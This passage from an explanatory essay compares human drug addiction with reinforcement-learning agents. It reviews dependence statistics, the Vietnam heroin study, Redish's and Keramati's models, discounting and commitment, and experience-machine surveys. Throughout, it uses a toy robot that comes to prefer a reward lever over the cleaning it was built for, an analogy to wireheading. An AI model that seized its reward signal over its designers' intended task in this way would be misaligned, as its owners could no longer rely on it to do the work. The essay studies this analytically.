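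| Drug | Users who become dependent (2011 estimate) | Time by which half of those cases appear | Users ever dependent (1994 survey) | Dependent people who reach remission (2011 estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 27 years | 32% | 83.7% |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 13 years | 15% | 90.6% |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 4 years | 17% | 99.2% |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 5 years | 9% | 97.2% |

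The 2011 figures are lifetime projections, while the 1994 figures count people who had already become dependent, so the 1994 figures should be lower. For nicotine, much of the gap probably comes from the definition of a user. The later survey counted people as cigarette users only if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, but counted them as cocaine or cannabis users if they had used the drug once. That threshold doesn't fully explain the high nicotine figure. Birge and colleagues (2018) pooled surveys from several countries and estimated that 69% of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least for a time, although daily smoking isn't the same as dependence.

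Newer estimates for cannabis are higher than the table's. In a review of studies published up to 2020, Leung and colleagues found that about 13% of users were dependent and 22% had a cannabis use disorder, a diagnosis that also includes milder problems.

Most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent. The ranking also doesn't follow the strength of the immediate effect, because a cigarette gives a much milder high than cocaine. The remission figures are probably too optimistic, since a household survey misses people who have died, are in prison or are homeless. They are also lifetime projections, and it took about 26 years for half of the people dependent on nicotine to reach remission, compared with 5 years for cocaine.

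### Heroin users who came home

The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers whose access to heroin changed abruptly when they left Vietnam, where the drug was cheap and very pure. She and her colleagues interviewed men who had returned to the United States in September 1971 and checked their answers with urine tests. Almost half of the enlisted men had tried opium or heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% reported having been addicted there.

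In *Vietnam veterans' rapid recovery from heroin addiction* (1993), Robins reports that only 5% of the men addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within ten months of their return. Within three years, 12% had relapsed, counting brief relapses. Few of the men addicted in Vietnam had received treatment after coming home.

About half of the men who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam used it again in the United States, so they hadn't simply lost access to it. Most of those who used it again didn't become addicted again. This fits poorly with the simple learning model, in which a robot that has come to prefer the lever returns to it whenever it can. But heroin at home was weaker, more expensive and riskier to buy, and the men no longer lived in a war zone. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the study which change mattered most.

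## Why some people are captured and others are not

In the toy model, every robot that presses its lever often enough ends up preferring it. But most people who try a drug never become dependent, and most of the soldiers who came home from Vietnam addicted to heroin soon stopped being addicted. Some variable that is the same for every robot must therefore differ between people or their situations. The earlier models suggest several candidates, some of which explain only why most people stay away from drugs, while others could explain why two people who try the same drug end up differently.

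### Access and first exposure

A robot without a lever can't learn to press one, so the models predict that capture depends first on access. *Smoking cessation among people with mental illness* reports that 23% of people who have ever used heroin become dependent on it. More than 40% of the soldiers who tried opium or heroin in Vietnam reported addiction. The two figures use different definitions of addiction, and soldiers at war differ from civilians in many other ways, but the difference is in the direction the models predict.

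Even in Vietnam, more than half of the men who tried the drug did not report addiction. Access explains differences between places and periods better than differences between people in the same unit.

People may also respond differently to their first doses. PsyPost's *Study with ‘never-smokers’ sheds light on the earliest stages of nicotine dependence* (2015) describes an experiment at Johns Hopkins in which 18 adults who had never smoked received very small amounts of nicotine. The researchers concluded that some people are far more vulnerable to nicotine addiction than others, though the sample was too small to show how common this vulnerability is.

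In the toy model, a small difference of this kind can have a large effect. The robot that values cleaning at 0.6 needed nine presses to prefer a lever that gave a reward of 1. If the lever gives only 0.65, the estimate after n presses is 0.65 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which passes 0.6 on the 25th press. If the lever gives 0.55, the robot never prefers it. So when two people differ only slightly in how much they enjoy a drug, one could come to prefer it and the other never do so, especially if both enjoy the rest of their lives about as much as the drug.

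### Judging by present goals

In his 2013 note on the delusion box, Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee what addiction would do to his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and others close to him, which he values now. He is reasoning like a planner that judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has.

The decision to try a drug also depends on how likely a person thinks dependence is. Suppose someone expects 5 units of enjoyment from trying a drug and a loss of 100 if it leads to dependence, both measured by present goals. Trying it is worthwhile only if the chance of dependence is below 5%. A person who believes the survey estimate for cocaine, about 21%, will refuse, while another with the same goals who thinks his own risk is 1% will try it.

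People also resist changes to some of their goals more than to others. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Someone who sees a cigarette as a threat to what he cares about has more reason to refuse it than someone who sees it as an acquired taste.

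The main objection is that many addicts have the same goals as Hibbard. They love their families, want to be healthy, and say they want to stop. The pain patient who begged her relatives to limit her access to her stimulator still cared about something besides the current. Addiction may therefore add a powerful want and leave the old values in place, which differs from the change Hibbard fears. If so, good values can keep a person from trying a drug but may not help much afterwards.

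Hibbard offers his remark as introspection, and it plausibly explains why many people never start. It can't explain why, when two people with similar values both start, one is captured and the other is not.

### Habit and planning

A person might keep using a drug he no longer wants if habit controls his behaviour. A planner predicts what an action will bring and considers whether it wants that outcome, while a habit stores only that the action is good in a certain situation. Researchers can tell the two apart by teaching a rat to press a lever for cheese and then making cheese nauseating. The rat stops pressing if it is planning and continues if it is acting from habit.

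*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reviews experiments in which animals shifted from planning to habit after long practice. Several studies found that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol push behaviour toward habit, and some theorists consider this shift the core of addiction.

An experiment described in Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* tested the idea in people. Participants learned to respond to stimuli that led to rewards, some of which then lost their value. People with a cocaine use disorder kept responding for the worthless outcomes significantly more often than the comparison group, while the two groups responded equally often for the valuable ones. This looks like habit, but the people with the disorder also did worse on a control task in which the researchers told everyone to ignore the worthless stimuli, so part of the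 difference may come from trouble holding back a response.

Cocaine use may also cause the weakness in planning. In *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight caused by self-administration*, rats first experienced two cues together without any reward. Later, one of the cues came to signal a reward, so a rat that can combine the two lessons should expect a reward after the other cue too. Rats that had taken cocaine were poor at this even after four weeks without the drug, but rats that had worked for sugar were not. So even if addicts plan less well than other people, that doesn't show they were weak planners before they began taking drugs.

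Addicts also plan. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop for drug money isn't following a well-practised routine, and that a teenager who smokes because he thinks it will make him attractive is planning with a false belief. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017), Keramati, Durand and colleagues go further and argue that compulsive drug-seeking is goal-directed behaviour serving a greatly increased need.

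Punishment should help distinguish planning from habit, since a planner ought to stop when drug use brings harm, but the results conflict. Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, model the brain as a hierarchy running from abstract choices down to detailed movements. In the model, early punishment makes the abstract levels reject the drug before the lower levels form a strong preference for it, but punishment after long use comes too late to prevent that preference. This matches experiments in which rats ignored harmful consequences only after prolonged use. Yet Keramati and colleagues report that electric shocks quickly suppressed cocaine-taking even in rats whose use had escalated. The results may differ because the rats had used the drug for different lengths of time, or because averages hide a minority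 of rats that persist despite punishment.

### Price and alternatives

The DoorKey agents stopped pressing when they had to give up more to do it. Drug users also respond to price. According to Redish, purchases fall only slightly as a low price rises, then fall steeply once the price passes a certain point. Addicts' purchases follow the same pattern, but the steep fall begins at a much higher price.

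The value of a drug also depends on what else is on offer. In one common test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose of cocaine, twice for the second, four times for the third, and so on, until it gives up. By this measure, rats value cocaine more than saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a choice between the two, most of them reliably chose saccharin. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. A minority of rats chose cocaine, and he notes that rats of this kind also cross an electrified floor to get the drug.

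The best-known experiment on alternatives is Rat Park. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and his colleagues in Canada kept some rats alone in small cages and others together in a large enclosure with objects to explore. Both groups had access to a morphine solution, and the isolated rats drank much more of it. The experiment became popular evidence that isolation causes addiction, but the researchers measured drinking differently in the two kinds of housing, and attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Petrie (1996) did not find that rats housed in groups drank less morphine.

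Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test, in which rats could press one lever for a drug or another for time with a second rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company over methamphetamine or heroin, even those that scored high on a scale of addiction-like behaviour. This preference weakened when the researchers delayed the company or punished rats for choosing it. Company therefore competed with the drug as another reward and did not make rats immune to it.

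In mice, further exposure to cocaine can undo such protection. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* studied mice that preferred a place where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute sessions of contact with another mouse in a different place removed this preference and kept it from returning after a little more cocaine. Four more cocaine sessions brought the preference back.

Some clinics apply the same principle by paying people to abstain. In a randomized trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994), 40 people dependent on cocaine received counselling, and half also earned vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. Their longest unbroken periods of abstinence averaged about 12 weeks, compared with about 6 weeks for the others. An ordinary incentive can therefore still influence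 people who are strongly attached to a drug.

Vouchers for abstinence can work without changing the drug, for the same reason a bonus can change what the robot does. If the robot gets 1 from its lever and 0.6 from cleaning, a bonus of more than 0.4 for each step of cleaning makes cleaning the better choice. Randomized trials show that incentives cause abstinence, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between addiction and poverty or loneliness. But a quarter of the voucher group still dropped out, so people offered the same incentive respond differently.

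### A learning signal that never settles

One explanation for unequal responses is that a drug interferes with learning. Normally, an animal stops learning once it predicts a reward correctly, because no prediction error remains. Brief bursts of dopamine seem to carry this error signal. Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) that cocaine produces dopamine directly, so the error signal never reaches zero.

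Let S_k be the situation just before taking the drug and S_l the situation just after. V is the learned value of a situation, R the ordinary reward, D the extra dopamine from the drug, and γ the discount factor, applied over a delay d. The error is

δ = max(γᵈ[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] − V(S_k) + D(S_l), D(S_l)),

and after each dose the learner adds a fraction η of it to the old value:

V(S_k) ← V(S_k) + ηδ.

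The growth follows in a few steps:

1. The error is the larger of two quantities, and one of them is D.
2. The error is therefore at least D after every dose, however high the learned value already is.
3. Each dose adds at least ηD, so n doses add at least nηD.
4. If D stays above zero, this sum has no limit.

Suppose R = 1 and D = 0.025, as in Redish's simulations, with η = 0.1, no delay and no value after the dose. The value of an ordinary reward of 1 would level off just below 1. The drug's value passes 1 after 36 doses and then rises by 0.0025 per dose, so it passes 2 after about 436 doses and 3 after about 836. It keeps rising because the formula prevents the error from falling below D. If D were only added to the error, the value would settle at 1.025.

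The model can explain why people enjoy a drug before they depend on it, since R dominates at first and D takes over slowly. It also predicts that vouchers will work best early, because the payment is fixed while the drug's value grows. But if that value grows without limit, everybody who keeps using the drug should eventually prefer it to any fixed alternative. Redish doubted that real growth is unbounded and tried a version in which dopamine's effect shrinks by 1% with each dose. In the example above, all the minimum steps together would then add at most 0.25. The modified model allows for individual differences, since people with a stronger or longer-lasting D would be more vulnerable.

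Redish's clearest testable prediction concerns *blocking*. If a tone already predicts food and a light then appears with the tone, an animal learns little about the light, because the food is no surprise. If the reward is instead a drug that always produces a prediction error, the animal should still learn about the light.

Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007, and blocking occurred as usual. Katherine Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's equation predicts that the remaining lever should gain value, because every dose produces a positive prediction error, but the rats' behaviour didn't fit this prediction. The model in its original form is therefore wrong about cocaine, at least for the average rat.

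In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) tested nicotine, which increases dopamine bursts more directly than cocaine does. They measured what share of each rat's lever presses were on the lever that turned on the second cue, using 134 rats. A share of 0.5 would mean no preference.

| Reward | First cue already predicted the reward | First cue did not predict the reward |
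| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. But neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue significantly more than chance, so the rats may have learned too little about it for blocking to show. Jaffe and colleagues then compared rats in the nicotine blocking group by how much they had pressed for the first cue. The top quarter's share of presses for the second cue was 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the bottom quarter. The food group showed no such difference.

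Redish takes this as evidence that his model applies to a vulnerable minority, which would explain why only some users lose control. But the evidence comes from seven rats that the researchers selected by their response to a similar cue, so the result needs a larger test.

The evidence from dopamine measurements is also mixed. Researchers have found the two surges that the model predicts, one at the cue and one at the drug, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in rats that had taken cocaine did not stop firing when an expected reward didn't arrive. Without that pause, which acts as a negative signal, a value that is too high would be hard to unlearn. Smith's *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* reports a study by Anna Konova and colleagues in which people with cocaine addiction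 had weaker prediction-error signals than people without it. Both differences could be effects of drug use as well as causes of it.

Gambling is a further problem because it can capture people without a drug. *Disordered gambling* objects that Redish's equation gives drugs a unique power to create addiction. Redish and colleagues later proposed a separate mechanism for gambling, in which a win raises the value of the game, but after a loss the gambler decides that the situation was different and so explains the loss away instead of learning from it. This could make a person with a big early win more vulnerable than one who lost at first, and problem gamblers do tend to have had a large win.

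### Satiation with a moving target

Homeostatic reward, which measures how much an outcome relieves a need, should protect against capture, since a satisfied animal has little left to gain. Keramati and colleagues explain how cocaine could overcome this protection. In their model, cocaine raises an internal variable, perhaps the level of dopamine in the striatum, and a dose is rewarding if it brings that variable closer to its ideal level, or set-point. Each dose also raises the set-point slightly, and abstinence lowers it only slowly, so repeated doses increase the need that the drug relieves.

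This fits an experiment by Ahmed and George Koob. Rats that could take cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and stable. Rats that could take it for six hours a day increased their intake until it was 200% higher than the first group's. In the model, the short-access rats have 23 hours a day for their set-points to recover, while the long-access rats have only 18.

In the simulations, the turning point is about three hours of access a day, when 21 hours of recovery just cancel the rise in the set-point. If recovery time is proportional to access time, each hour with the drug requires seven hours without it. An animal with six hours of access would need 42 hours to recover but gets only 18, so its set-point climbs from day to day. The model also predicts that five weeks of restricted access wouldn't fully reverse the escalation.

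In the model, slightly longer binges can be enough to make one of two similar people escalate while the other remains a stable user. The model can also explain why some users stay at a steady level for years. It gives a weaker account of differences between animals with identical access, because it assumes they started with different set-points and doesn't explain why. It applies best to drugs whose users regulate their dose, such as cocaine and methamphetamine.

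Christensen, Silberberg and colleagues (2008), in *Demand for Cocaine and Food over Time*, reinterpreted Ahmed and Koob's data and found that cocaine's power to motivate rats grew with experience, while food's did not. This fits both a rising set-point and Redish's growing value. Dezfouli (2009) combined the two ideas by keeping Redish's extra dopamine and adding a reward threshold that rises with use, so that the same dose later counts for less. The average rat's behaviour fits the homeostatic models better than Redish's original one. Redish has suggested that these models may describe users who aren't addicted, while a different process takes over in those who are.

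### Chance and biology

The inbred mice that kept pressing for light despite shocks had almost the same genes and training as those that gave up. So chance must be able to produce large differences, whether through brain development, early experience or the exact position of an optical fibre. Among the toy learners, identical robots with the same lever can also behave differently for thousands of steps just because one happened to press it early.

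People also differ genetically. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. A review by Goldman, Oroszi and Ducci (2005) put the heritability of addiction between about 39% for hallucinogens and 72% for cocaine. Heritability is the share of the differences within a population that is associated with genetic differences, so the cocaine figure doesn't mean that 72% of any one person's addiction comes from genes. Heritability can also change if access to a drug or its price changes.

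These figures show that inherited differences matter a lot, but not which variable they act on. Researchers do know this for one gene that affects alcohol dependence, ALDH2. Many people of East Asian descent have a variant that slows the breakdown of acetaldehyde, a toxic product of alcohol. Drinking makes them flushed and nauseous, and they have a much lower risk of alcohol dependence. In the robot model, this variant adds a penalty to each press. Other genes could change how pleasant a drug is, how fast a person learns from it, or how much they care about the future, so biology is compatible with the other explanations.

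### Binding a later self

People who care little about the future should be easier to capture, because a drug brings its reward quickly and does its harm later. Redish reports that addicts discount delayed rewards unusually fast and that the rate of discounting predicts relapse. Exercises in vividly imagining future events can slow discounting, and recent studies suggest that they also reduce drug use. It isn't clear whether the slower discounting causes the reduction.

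Economists and psychologists disagree about what kind of discounting is involved. In their 1988 theory of *rational addiction*, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assume that people foresee the effects of their choices and maximize their total discounted benefit. In their model, using a drug raises the value of using it again, and a person becomes addicted if this feedback outweighs the harm. Becker and Murphy can explain differences between people by how much each person discounts the future, how much that person has used the drug before, and events such as divorce or job loss.

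The psychologist George Ainslie argues that people discount future rewards *hyperbolically* rather than by a constant factor for each day of delay. A reward r after a delay of d days is then worth r/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and a smoker can get a reward of 5 from a cigarette or 10 from feeling healthier three days later.

| Time of the choice | Value of the cigarette | Value of abstaining | Preference |
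| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five days before | 0.83 | 1.11 | Abstain |
| Two days before | 1.67 | 1.67 | Neither |
| When the cigarette is at hand | 5 | 2.5 | Smoke |

With a constant discount factor, the preference between smoking the cigarette and abstaining never reverses. At γ = 0.9 per day, abstaining is worth 1.46 times as much as the cigarette at every point before the choice, while at γ = 0.7 it is always worth less.

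The two theories therefore make different predictions about commitment. Five days ahead, the hyperbolic smoker would give up as much as 0.28 to put the cigarette out of reach, while a rational addict would give up nothing because his later self will do what he wants now. In a 1974 experiment by Ainslie, some pigeons behaved like the hyperbolic smoker. They learned to peck a key that removed a later temptation, so that they would receive a larger reward afterwards.

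People do this too. Some drinkers take disulfiram, which makes alcohol sickening by blocking the step in its breakdown that the ALDH2 variant slows. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. About 11% accepted. Smokers offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year.

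Most smokers declined such contracts, but it is hard to reconcile rational addiction with the fact that some wanted them. The best-known evidence for rational addiction is that people smoke less when they expect higher prices later. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) applied the usual statistical test to other goods and found that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes, so the test can't establish much. Redish proposed another way to separate the theories, which is to check whether experienced users respond less and less to price. In his 2004 paper, he treated this as a prediction of his own model and not of rational addiction. In his 2021 review, however, he also attributed it to Becker and Murphy's rational addiction model, so it may not distinguish the two.

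Commitment can explain why some people with strong impulses avoid capture. It works only for people who foresee that their preferences will reverse and can bind themselves in a way they can't later undo. The robot that won't touch its lever because it foresees what the first press would do to it doesn't need to bind itself, as long as it never starts to prefer the lever.

### Refusing in advance

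Drugs are a poor test of what people think about direct reward, because they also bring illness, expense and disgrace. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine without these drawbacks. It could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and they would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to feel as if they do.

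In surveys, most participants decline the experience machine. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% did. Some gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as fear that the machine might break down, so not every refusal reflects a concern for reality.

People might also refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could stay or leave. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) kept the original choice of whether to enter, but replaced the tank with a pill in some versions.

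| Survey | Choice | Share who choose the machine or pill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Brigard | Stay, with no information about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, when in reality one is a prisoner | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, when in reality one is a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
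| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that improves a person's abilities | 89% |

People don't care only about pleasant experience, or above all about reality, because many declined to enter the machine and many chose to stay in it when leaving meant going to prison.

Suppose that some people always choose reality, some always choose the machine, and the rest keep whatever they have. In Hindriks and Douven's survey, 71% refused to enter the machine, which would be the first and third groups together. In De Brigard's neutral version, 54% would leave it, which would be the first group alone. Under these assumptions, 54% choose reality, 29% choose the machine and 17% stay where they are. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this split is only illustrative, but it suggests that attachment to the status quo explains part of the refusal and that many people value something besides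 pleasure.

People's responses to the pills support the same conclusion. Almost everybody accepted a pill that would make them more capable, so they didn't object to changing their brains as such. They objected more when the change would replace their activities, which is similar to Hibbard's reason for avoiding methamphetamine.

Still, people who answer a questionnaire about the machine risk nothing and haven't yet used it, so their answers reflect the values they hold beforehand. Plugging in or taking a drug may change how a person judges the next opportunity. These surveys may therefore help explain why most people wouldn't start, but they are weak evidence about who would stop once they had started.

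### Which explanations have the most support

The order below is a judgement. It gives the most weight to randomized trials with people, less to consistent results from large human studies, and the least to introspection or small animal experiments.

| Explanation | What it explains best | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price, alternatives and access | Differences between situations, including who stops | Randomized trials, animal experiments and the Vietnam study |
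| Inherited biology | Differences between people with similar access | Many twin studies and a known mechanism for alcohol |
| Fast discounting and failures of commitment | Who starts, and who relapses | Consistent correlations, with cause and effect unclear |
| A rising set-point | Why long access leads to escalation | Good fit to rat experiments with cocaine |
| A shift from planning to habit | Use that continues after the user stops wanting the drug | Differences in patients that drug use itself may cause |
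| Present goals and refusal in advance | Why most people never start | Introspection and hypothetical choices |
| An error signal that never settles | Possibly a vulnerable minority | Failed predictions for cocaine and a small positive result for nicotine |

Chance has no row because it can affect any of these variables. The ranking would probably change for a particular drug, since nicotine, alcohol and cocaine act on the brain in different ways.

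People differ from reinforcement learners in several ways that limit the comparison. People have no single reward counter. Redish distinguishes several decision systems that compete for control, and a person can want a drug through one system and reject it through another. Byrnes adds that the brain computes part of its reward from its own predictions. Someone short of salt can get a reward from just thinking about a salty cracker, before tasting it. In the robot, by contrast, the reward program is separate from beliefs about the world.

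The robot also lives in an unchanging flat where nobody judges it, sells it anything or gets it addicted. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) criticizes existing models for ignoring the psychological and social sides of addiction. A model can represent a lost job or a lonely evening as a lower reward for doing something else, but this doesn't explain how drug use leads to the job loss.

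Most importantly, people have no designer, so they have no intended reward. An owner who built a robot to clean can say it has failed if it stays at its lever. Evolution shaped human rewards without intending anything, and a person may knowingly choose a pleasure that does nothing for his survival. Persistence despite great suffering doesn't distinguish people who are captured from those who are not, either. Redish gives the example of the poet Osip Mandelstam, whom people admire for continuing to write after Stalin sent him to the gulag. Redish therefore separates the scientific question of why someone persists from the decision about whether the behaviour is harmful enough to treat, which he considers a choice for society.
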